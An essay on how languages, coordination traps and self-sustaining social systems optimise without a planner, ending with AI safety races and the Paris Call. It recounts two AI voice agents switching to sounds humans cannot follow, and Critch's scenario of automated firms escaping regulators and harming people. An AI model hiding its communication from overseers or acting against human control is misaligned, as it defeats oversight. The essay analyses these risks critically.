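*Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008), by the psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, argues that children learn grammar so readily because languages have adapted to human brains. Forms that children find hard to learn disappear. A child's guesses about grammar are usually right, on this view, because earlier children with similar brains made the same guesses. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, have concluded instead that children are born with much of their grammar. The paper argues against this on the grounds that languages change far faster than genes, so brains could not have adapted to the arbitrary details of any grammar before those details changed.

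Memory is one of the limits Christiansen and Chater have in mind. People forget the exact sounds of a sentence almost immediately, so they have to group them into larger chunks as they listen. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale, Christiansen and colleagues tested whether this limit alone could create structure. They asked each person to recall meaningless sequences, then gave their answers to the next person to learn. The sequences came to share statistical properties with language, although nobody was using them to communicate.

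The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had made a related argument in *The Symbolic Species* (1997), comparing language to a symbiont, an organism that lives in close partnership with another. Gut bacteria, for example, reproduce inside people and help them digest food. Similarly, a language needs human brains to reproduce, and people have come to depend on language. Deacon thought languages and brains had adapted to each other, with languages changing quickly to suit children and brains changing slowly to suit language.

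Comparing a language to gut bacteria explains how it can be well adapted without being intelligent, since the bacteria do not plan either. But unlike a bacterium, which has its own genes and a cell wall, a language has no clear boundary. English speakers borrowed "beef" from French without adopting French grammar. People mostly copy words and constructions, which are memes, and it is not obvious that English as a whole reproduces at all.

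Still, the parts of a language affect one another. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of the Great Vowel Shift, which began in Middle English. When speakers raised one long vowel, it came too close to a neighbouring vowel and left a gap. Other vowels then moved, until the whole system had changed. Nobody directed this, and an observer could follow each step without assuming that English had a goal.

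Kirby and his colleagues describe the structure in their experiment as "an adaptive response by language to the problem of being transmitted". The languages had no foresight or aim to survive, although the phrase, read literally, suggests they did. They kept losing words because each student passed on whatever that student happened to remember. Outside a laboratory, people would soon abandon or repair a language with two words for 27 things, so an agent that wanted to survive and could foresee this would have stopped losing words well before that point.

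### Whether a language steers its speakers

A language might still have something like goals if it directed what people think and do. Linguistic relativity is the hypothesis that the language people speak affects how they think, either by determining their thought (the strong form) or only by influencing it (the weak form).

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review much of the evidence. Russian speakers have to choose between two words for blue, "goluboy" (light) and "siniy" (dark), and they tell two blues apart faster when the colours fall on opposite sides of this boundary. The advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, but not when they do a spatial one, which suggests that they are using the words while they look at the colours.

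Swedish speakers describe duration as length, and they misjudge how much time has passed when they see a long line on a screen. Spanish speakers describe duration as quantity and are misled by a filling container instead. Bilinguals make whichever error matches the language they are tested in. The Pirahã of Brazil, who have no exact number words, can match a large set of objects one for one, but they fail when they have to remember how many there were.

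Some well-known results have not been replicated. One study reported that colour words affect perception more strongly on the right side of the visual field, which feeds the half of the brain that usually handles language. Researchers later ran ten versions of such experiments with 230 observers and found effects of colour categories, but no difference between the two sides. People who have lost most of their language through brain damage can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking, which is also good evidence against the strong hypothesis.

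The clearest measurements compare people with and without a verbal task, and not speakers of different languages:

| Experiment | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Naming the ink colour of words for other colours (the Stroop effect) | 110 seconds for 100 items, against 63 for plain squares |
| Describing a face before picking it out of a line-up, original studies | 22 to 25 percentage points fewer correct choices |
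| The same, describing it immediately, in 31 laboratories | 4 points fewer |
| The same, describing it after 20 minutes, in 22 laboratories | 16 points fewer |

Words can clearly get in the way of seeing and remembering, but by amounts that depend heavily on the details of the task.

The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of languages that can describe the future in the present tense, such as German, were about 30% more likely to save money in a given year. But languages from the same family share a history as well as a grammar, so they are not independent evidence. When Chen and the linguists Seán Roberts and James Winters allowed for this, the correlation generally weakened, and under their strictest tests it was no longer statistically significant.

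Even a large effect on thought would not show that a language has goals of its own. A Russian speaker who distinguishes two blues slightly faster does not benefit the Russian language by doing so. Better evidence would be speakers who spread a language even though it harmed them, in a way that no person's or organisation's goals could explain. The spread of a language does sometimes harm people. French schools, for example, used to punish children for speaking Breton, but officials wanted a unified nation, so the French state's goals explain the policy without assuming that the French language has any. Language is therefore strong evidence that optimisation can happen without an agent, but weak evidence for an agent with goals of its own.

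### Language models join the chain

Until recently, people learned language only from other people. Now they also pick up words from language models, which learned them from people. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much published text was written or edited with the help of these models: at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and by the end of that year about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text of corporate ones.

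The models' vocabulary has also spread to speech. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of some 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The overuse seems to come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings, so the raters' preferences may have affected how other people talk.

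People can change their vocabulary without changing what they mean, and Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that a phrase produced by a machine lasts only if people and institutions keep using it. But models also narrow the range of what people write. In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar cite, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a model, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

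Small biases can have a large effect on how language develops. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. Separate groups arrived at similar categories, although individuals varied widely and their shared biases were weak. A slight preference shared by a few popular AI models could plausibly have a similar effect on their users.

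Some of language models' learning biases resemble people's. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression* (2025), Imel and Zaslavsky gave Google's Gemini 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3 random colour-naming systems made of invented words, and used each model's answers as the next generation's examples. Over the generations, the systems became more efficient and more like human ones, though Llama's stayed simpler than those of many human languages.

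Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a closer parallel to the 2008 experiment. A model wrote 50,000 passages, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and that copy wrote the next 50,000, with the process repeating for ten generations. Their measure of structure, which again compares similarity of meaning with similarity of form, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When another model selected the 70% of passages that conveyed their content best, the final score was 0.48. Keeping a random 70% gave only 0.33, so the benefit came from selecting for usefulness rather than from discarding 30% of the passages.

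Without a filter, irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. "Wrung" gave way to "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Guo and his colleagues used small models from 2023 and added no new human writing to the chains after the start. Other researchers have found that models can avoid this kind of decline if their makers add machine-written text to human text instead of replacing it.

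Machines that talk only to one another may have little use for a language that suits human learners. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English, confirmed that they were both AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human could follow. The agents were not limited to the rate of human speech, which is about 39 bits of information per second and hardly varies across the 17 languages that researchers have compared.

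## How competition produces results that nobody wants

Unplanned processes can serve people well, as the colour words of every language do, but they can also leave everyone who takes part in them worse off. The best-known account of how this happens is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch is a god of banks, armies and smokestacks, and used it to answer the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. Alexander doesn't believe in the demon, but thinks that imagining one helps people notice that nobody is in charge.

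His explanation starts with a competition for one thing, such as customers, votes or territory. Someone finds a way to win more of it by sacrificing something else that everyone values, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once everyone has made it, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. One of his examples is families competing for houses near good schools. A family that sends a second parent out to work can outbid the rest. When most families have done this, each gets roughly the house it would have had anyway, but has less time at home and less financial security.

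### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example is a lake with 1,000 separately owned fish farms. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs its owner $300 a month. If k farms pollute, a polluting farm earns 1000 − k dollars a month and a filtering farm earns 700 − k.

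An owner's own farm counts towards k if it pollutes. If m of the other 999 farms pollute, the owner earns 1000 − (m + 1) = 999 − m by polluting and 700 − m by filtering. Polluting therefore earns the owner $299 more, whatever the others do.

| Other farms that pollute | Owner's earnings with a filter | Owner's earnings without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $499 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

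If all the owners follow this reasoning, they all pollute and earn nothing, although each would earn $700 if they all filtered. Universal pollution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Universal filtering would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The lake is a trap because universal pollution is the only equilibrium, even though every owner would prefer that they all filter.

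Getting the last farm to filter is harder. If 999 farms filter and one pollutes, the polluter earns $999 and would lose $299 by filtering too, so the change is not a Pareto improvement unless the other farms compensate it. That would cost them about 30 cents each, but then every other owner would have a reason to threaten to pollute.

A fine of more than $299 a month makes filtering more profitable than polluting. With a fine of $300, an owner earns a dollar more by filtering, however many neighbours pollute. This assumes that the inspector catches every polluter every month. If a polluter has a one-in-sixteen chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 16 × $299, or $4,784. A pact without a fine leaves the incentive to pollute unchanged. In Alexander's story, the owners sign such a pact, one of them breaks it and earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the others soon disconnect their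 filters.

### Coordination games and selection

Alexander also imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates the system but obeys for fear of the others.

Obeying a state is a coordination game, in which people want to do what others are doing and there is more than one equilibrium. If everyone else stopped obeying, no citizen would want to keep obeying alone. By contrast, a fish farmer gains by polluting even when all the neighbouring farmers filter their waste.

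People can escape a bad equilibrium in a coordination game if they have good reason to expect that the others will switch. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in September 1967, and once the other drivers had changed sides, nobody was tempted to stay on the left. Announcing a day for everyone on the lake to install a filter would not work, because each of them would still be tempted to go without one.

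An announcement also fails when going first is dangerous, as in the country of electric shocks. The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that a dissenter there could start with close relatives, who would be unlikely to kill a family member. The family could then talk to friends one at a time, until enough people knew that they all agreed. This would work only if nobody they told was an informer.

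Selection can also produce a result similar to the trap's. In another of Alexander's examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and make art in their spare time. When the island fills up, rats that look for food instead of making art leave more descendants, and after some generations there are no artists left, even though no rat has changed its mind. The same thing could happen on the lake if each farm owed a bank $650 a month. Once 51 farms polluted, every farm with a filter would earn $649 and fail, while the polluters would earn $949.

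Persuading owners doesn't help, because those who are persuaded go out of business. A fine works only if it also applies to whoever buys their farms. It is less clear that nobody wants the result. The last rat on the island to make art would have hated what the island became, but the rats living there now descend from rats that cared more about food, so they may not mind. Selection among real firms also seems to be slow, so scrupulous owners might survive for years.

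Nintil complains that Alexander combines several different problems and presents them as one large problem. One of Alexander's examples is the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both have to pay but only the winner gets the dollar, so people can end up bidding far more than it is worth. Nintil attributes the overbidding to ignorance, since people who understand the rules don't play. Cancer, another of Alexander's examples, doesn't involve choices, because a cell cannot consider alternatives. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because a remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

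### What holds the traps back

Alexander names four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they need until others arrive, and he thinks modern humanity is in a similar period. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who gives slaves no food or sleep soon gets less work out of them. The third is that competition often rewards those who give people what they want, so a coffee plantation has to please its customers and offer terms that workers will accept. The fourth is coordination, through laws, guilds, religions and friendships that change which behavior is rewarded.

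He expects technology to weaken these protections. For example, a plantation that buys coffee-picking robots no longer needs to attract workers. Coordination is also vulnerable, because the people in the institutions that provide it compete too. A politician who tries to end subsidies to business may lose donors, and then the election, to an opponent who keeps the subsidies. A country that protects what its people value can still lose to a foreign rival that does not.

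Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden," and a garden needs a gardener. He does not trust a human ruler with the job, since anyone powerful enough to end every trap may turn out to be another Stalin. He hopes instead for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. In the lake example, this would be an inspector who sees everything and whom nobody can bribe or dismiss. But nobody could correct the inspector if it wanted the wrong thing, and Alexander himself says that a superintelligence with a worthless goal would be the ultimate trap. If several groups were racing to build the superintelligence, they would also be tempted to take less care in getting its values right.

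### Fishers and farmers who wrote their own rules

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it, because each gains by adding animals while all bear the cost. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, which she called common-pool resources. It is hard to keep people from using them, and what one person takes is no longer available to others.

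Hardin's herders are in a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Ostrom pointed out that investigators keep the suspects apart, whereas herders and fishers can meet, talk and change the rules.

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, found a way to share the best fishing spots. About a hundred of them had been fighting over these spots, sometimes violently. After some ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of places and drew lots each September to decide where each boat would start. Every day the boats moved one place east until January, and then one place west until May, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers hardly needed to pay anyone to watch for cheats, because a cheat at a good spot would meet the boat whose turn it was.

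Ostrom and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find out how common such arrangements were. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish and where. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than among those run by government agencies. The team later collected data on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, where those run by farmers tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than those run by the government.

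The successful rules differed so much from place to place that Ostrom gave up looking for the best ones. Instead she identified eight broader features that long-lasting systems tended to have and failed ones to lack, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
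4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, there are several layers of organisation.

Michael Cox and his colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies that had assessed these principles, and about two-thirds supported them. Such evidence may make these arrangements look somewhat more successful than they are, because researchers have more time to find the ones that last. Farmers may also have taken on the canals that were easiest to run, although the first Nepalese comparison allowed for differences in the environment.

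Ostrom claimed only that people sometimes escape such results. Her team ran experiments in which eight people could invest tokens in a shared resource, and would earn the most if they invested 36 between them. In theory, selfish players would invest 64. At first, groups that could not communicate invested even more. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines earned 90% of the maximum, even after paying the fines.

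Rules imposed from outside can produce worse results than no rules. In an experiment with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests, some groups could talk to each other, while others faced an official limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The groups with the official limit harvested more than the groups that could talk. Weak enforcement had apparently discouraged voluntary restraint without being strict enough to replace it.

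Her approach therefore works best where users know one another and can see what others take. Alexander's lake has clear boundaries, but waste is harder to see than a boat. The atmosphere is also a common-pool resource, but its billions of users cannot all know one another.

### Paying to punish

Someone has to impose a fine, and each owner on the lake would rather leave that trouble to the others. Punishing a polluter is itself a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people will pay to punish even when they have nothing to gain.

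They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could give some to a common project. The student's earnings were then

π = 20 − g + 0.4G,

where g is the student's own gift and G is the total from the group. Giving a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens but earns the group as a whole 0.6, since all four members receive 0.4. If everyone gives everything, each earns 32, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 20. A purely selfish student gives nothing.

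In half of the rounds, students could punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Each punishment point reduced the other student's earnings by 10%, and the first point cost the punisher one token. Suppose three students give everything and the fourth gives nothing. The fourth earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens, compared with 32 for giving everything. If each of the others spends one token on punishment, the fourth student's earnings fall by 30% to 30.8 tokens, which is less than they would have earned by giving everything.

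| Average gift in the final round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group for all ten rounds | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group in every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students paid to punish one another, even among strangers, and they punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the average of the rest of the group. If everyone were selfish and knew that the others were too, nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would fear punishment in the earlier ones, and it would make no difference. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and suggest that this anger makes the threat of punishment credible.

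Punishment is worthwhile only if it costs less than the group gains from it. In the final round, the gifts in the fixed groups imply average earnings of 30.9 tokens with punishment and 21.9 without, before subtracting the cost of punishment. If punishment cost more than nine tokens per person, the group would have earned more by tolerating free riders. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that the losses outweigh the gains in some experiments, although punishment becomes more likely to benefit the group when people interact for longer or coordinate whom they punish.

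The results also depend on the rules and on who is playing. *Punishment*, a review of the research, reports that most studies favourable to punishment gave punished players no way to retaliate. Across 18 societies, the chance to punish raised cooperation more in richer countries with high trust. There were also signs that favourable studies were more likely to be published.

In some places, free riders punish the people who contribute. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found that this undermined cooperation in an ordinary public goods game in southern Europe. But punishment worked well, and people used it less, when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group earned. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. This second game is closer to a coordination game, because anyone who contributes less than the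 others also reduces their own earnings.

Punishment also enforces whatever rule people happen to have. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, the system survives only because the citizens punish one another without fail.

### Whether a little unselfishness is enough

Nintil argues that Alexander is too gloomy because he assumes people are entirely selfish, and that many traps would disappear if people were only 95% selfish. In the lake example, polluting gains an owner $299 and costs the neighbours $999 in total, so an owner will filter only if they value a neighbour's dollar at more than about 30 cents of their own. An owner who values it at five cents counts the damage as about $50 and still pollutes, but would run a filter that cost $50.

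Slight unselfishness helps when doing the right thing requires little sacrifice compared with the harm it prevents, but it is fragile. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments without punishment, in which people began by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73% gave nothing. Many people will cooperate if others do, but stop when they feel exploited.

Nintil also points out that most real dilemmas are repeated, so people can reward cooperation and stop cooperating with those who cheat. This works well between two trading partners, but on the lake, an owner who retaliates against a polluter by polluting also hurts 998 innocent neighbours. Ostrom's team found no group that used the harshest form of this strategy, in which everyone stops cooperating for good after a single breach.

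Nintil proposes a contract for the lake that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. An owner who signs loses nothing if someone else refuses, and earns $700 a month if everyone signs. Even completely selfish owners could reach this agreement.

However, any owner can refuse to sign until the others pay. If one of them demands $100 a month from each of the other 999, that owner will earn $100,600 and the rest $600 each. Nintil notes that the total is still $700,000 and leaves the dispute to the courts. But every owner can make the same demand, and if several do, they may never reach a deal. The contract could instead take effect once 990 owners have signed. Ten could then stay out and earn $990 each while those who signed earned $690, so every owner would want to be one of the ten.

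Countries have no court that can reliably fine them. Nintil answers that countries are still far from the worst outcome, since Canada and Mexico live safely beside a much stronger neighbour and nuclear stockpiles have shrunk. But it accepts that the world might need global institutions to deal with nuclear or biological terrorism. The lake can tolerate a few polluters because each costs its neighbours only a dollar a month, whereas a single release of an engineered disease could be catastrophic even if everyone else had kept the rules.

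## How an egregore differs from a coordination trap

Every owner on Alexander's lake would be better off under a fine that applied to all of them, so none has much reason to fight it. By contrast, a regulator who fines a bank for its sales practices may face lawyers and lobbyists, as well as managers who look for another way to earn the money. Yet writers use the name Moloch both for traps like the lake and for systems that resist correction.

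Alexander personified the system because doing so "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent" (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*). LessWrong's entry on egregores uses the name more literally. It describes egregores as programs that run on groups of people and have some power to keep themselves going, and Moloch as the egregore made up of all coordination failures. Kulveit's research group, in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, uses the plural "molochs" for patterns that might emerge among many AI systems, acquire some agency and start to pursue their own goals.

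Personification can be useful even when it is false. The blogger kylescot reports in *But actually, egregores* that picturing such processes as a villain made them easier to take seriously and led to more careful use of social media. But a coordination trap has no plans, so someone who believes in the villain may waste time looking for them.

### Four tests

Dennett's intentional stance gives a general test for agency. Four narrower questions are easier to answer about a particular case:

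1. Would the pattern vanish if everyone in it could commit at once to leaving?
2. Does it find new means when something blocks it?
3. Does it recruit members and replace those who leave?
4. Does it keep a model of its surroundings and act on it?

The question about leaving, taken literally, does not separate traps from agents, because a bank with no staff or customers would vanish too. A more informative question is whether people would accept a binding offer to leave together. If they would, the pattern continues only because they cannot commit to leaving, which is characteristic of a trap. A yes to any of the other questions is evidence of an agent.

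| | Polluted lake | Bank | Ideology | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would people agree to leave together? | Yes, every owner would gain | Most would not | Few believers would | Hardly anyone would |
| Does it find new means when blocked? | No, though an owner might | Yes | Yes, if it has organisers | No, though speakers might |
| Does it recruit and replace members? | It does not recruit, but a new owner has the same incentive | Yes, it hires | Yes, through believers | Children learn it, but nobody needs to recruit them |
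| Does it keep a model and act on it? | No, each owner has a separate one | Yes, in its accounts and forecasts | Partly, in a shared picture of the world | Its words carry knowledge, but it does not act |
| Diagnosis | Trap | Agent | Agent where organised | Neither |

The ideology is the hardest case. In 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court closed the Islamist Welfare Party, and in 2001 it closed the party's successor, the Virtue Party. Within months, former members founded two more parties, one of which has governed Turkey since 2002. Politicians with careers and mailing lists found these new means, although the ideology itself can look like the agent that did. An ideology whose believers never meet would be much harder to call an agent.

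A system can be both a trap and an agent. Nearly everyone under a hated dictatorship might agree to abandon it if they could all do so on the same day. But the dictatorship also recruits guards, keeps files on its critics and closes the escape routes people find. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, by contrast, the citizens enforce the rules on one another and nobody needs to plan anything.

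### Curing a trap and playing in one

An egregore can solve a coordination trap, as when a state fines polluters. The state can pay inspectors, replace them when they retire and collect fines from unwilling owners, none of which a single fish farmer can do. But an egregore also has its own goals. For example, a finance ministry that depended on the fines would have a reason to keep some polluters in business.

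An egregore can also be a player in a trap. After the First World War, the leading naval powers were building battleships largely because their rivals were. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit them, and the battleship race stopped for more than a decade, which is what should happen in a trap once everyone commits together. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits in 1930.

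Admirals and ministers, not the race itself, shifted the competition from battleships to cruisers, because they still wanted their own navies to be stronger than their rivals'. An agreement that ends one trap therefore leaves those caught in it free to start another.

### Whether egregores prevent a cure

Valentine's essay "We're Already in AI Takeoff", posted to LessWrong in March 2022, describes a third relation, in which egregores stop people from escaping a trap. Valentine argues that superhuman intelligences already exist and run on human minds. The essay calls them hypercreatures, and its examples include communism and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Valentine says they compete for land, money and political power, and above all for people's attention and loyalty.

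Valentine says that if the whole world agreed AI was dangerous, making it safe would just be a problem to solve. The will to do so is missing because most people cannot think about the danger without panicking or going numb. Valentine puts this down partly to accident. Advertising, for example, wears away people's sense of their own worth, which makes them easier for any hypercreature to capture. The rest is supposedly closer to intentional. When some people begin to think clearly, hypercreatures evolve new weapons against them, and captured people use their intelligence to dismiss the warnings.

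Valentine concludes that researchers who try to align AI are working on the wrong part of the problem, because hypercreatures have shaped the researchers' own values. Valentine argues that people should first learn to notice what has captured them, and help friendlier hypercreatures, such as science, to grow.

In one of Valentine's more down-to-earth examples, Americans have to file complicated income tax returns although the technology exists to make this easy. Lobbying explains it, but Valentine asks what is behind the lobbying, and answers that the chief executive of TurboTax, a tax-filing product, would not keep the job without serving the hypercreature. The American tax authority offered some people free online filing in 2024 and 2025 and then withdrew it, so a remedy can indeed fail. But a company that profits from complicated filing is enough to explain the lobbying, and such a company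 passes all the tests for an agent on its own.

The claim about AI is harder to check, because if doubting the danger is a symptom of capture, every doubter confirms the theory, including those who have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

Alexander, one of the essay's critics, replied that the people who had contributed most to AI safety had mostly worked directly on the problems. As far as he knew, none of them had made a project of fighting egregores. A defender answered that these people tended to be free of the influences Valentine describes, so their success was no evidence against the essay. Both could be right, but then these researchers would have been free of egregores from the start, and the essay would still need to show that people can become free of them by trying.

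Another commenter said, without counting cases, that movements to free people from society's bad ideas never succeed, and that their members almost always end up in the grip of worse ones. The commenter's comparison with science is more telling. The founders of modern science wanted to know how objects fall or how animals evolve, and they developed better habits of thought along the way, without first setting out to free themselves from society. If that is correct, science, Valentine's best example of a friendly hypercreature, is evidence for working on the problem directly.

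A third critic doubted that ideas could evolve into anything as capable as the essay suggests. The critic argued that people change ideas so freely when they repeat them that a complicated design would break down before selection could improve it. Valentine pointed to the Crusades and the Nazis as proof that ideas can be powerful. The critic agreed but thought chance might explain such movements just as well as evolution does.

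In the same exchange, Valentine said that hypercreatures have very little foresight and would be as shocked as anyone by the arrival of human-level AI. This is a large concession, because a pattern that cannot foresee AI cannot be opposing AI safety to protect itself from AI. It might still make people worse at thinking, as a noisy office does, but then the task would be to remove an obstacle rather than defeat an opponent.

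It is also unclear whether the technical problem of getting one AI to do what its developers intend can wait. Yudkowsky, replying to the announcement from Kulveit's group, argued that this problem is far harder and more lethal than any other conflict of goals in the field. People would still have to solve it in a world without egregores.

### When replacing the participants changes nothing

Both traps and egregores can survive the departure of anyone in them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process with this property a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His summary, quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, gives wars and economies as the obvious examples.

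His simplest example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that friend alone.

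Critch applies the idea to AI in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water.

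Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports, but business moves to countries with looser rules and stricter countries relax theirs. The ending is the same because competitive pressure works as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. It eliminates slower ways of producing things, whoever uses them.

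He advises against calling such a process an agent. A loose definition of "agent" could include anything that runs on several people and keeps working when one of them is disturbed, but he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. The tests support his view, since a bank makes plans and a polluted lake does not, even though both can outlast the people involved.

One reader of the post asked at what point in the story a company that faithfully served its shareholders would start to act against their interests. The lake example suggests that no company has to, because every farm there serves its owner and the owners still end up with nothing. Another reader asked for evidence of even one such process, including its cause. This is a fair request, since the versions of Critch's story all end the same way partly because he wrote them all. A real control loop should leave traces,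 such as companies that tried to hold back and then lost customers to those that did not.

### The AI race and the Paris Call

Critch counts a "race to the bottom" on safety among AI companies as one of these processes, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. He also notes research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards in other industries.

The companies have long said that they want to avoid disaster. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months earlier, the signatories of an open letter had asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023.

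On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign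 Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They did not promise to build less powerful systems or to build them more slowly. The declaration has no penalties, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power. It is also unclear whether verification is among the matters needing urgent results. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it, but the Canadian text has the same sentence without the word.

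The race as a whole does badly on the tests for an agent. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and within weeks the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version with slower connections that met the new rules. Nvidia, rather than the race as a whole, found new means when blocked. Companies and governments also do their own recruiting and forecasting, and no central body monitors whether the race continues.

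It is harder to say whether the race is a trap, because that depends on what the companies believe. Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100. If only one hurries, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. A system built in a hurry has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, which destroys the prize and causes each company a loss of D. A company that hurries alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1D, and if both hurry, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1D.

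| What one laboratory can expect | If a disaster costs it 100 | If a disaster costs it 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It hurries alone | 80 | 40 |
| Only its rival hurries | −10 | −50 |
| Both hurry | 35 | −5 |

If a disaster causes a loss of 100, each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, and both end up with 35 instead of 50. They are in the same position as the fish farmers. If the loss is more than 400, a laboratory that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, so the laboratories are in a coordination game. But however large the loss, a laboratory that is sure its rival will hurry does better by hurrying too, because it faces the danger either way.

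A laboratory might also think that the chance of disaster is close to zero. It would then see nothing to gain from an agreement to be careful, so it would not be in a coordination trap. Everyone outside the laboratories could still be in danger, just as a fish farm can pollute a downstream village's water while its own stays clean.

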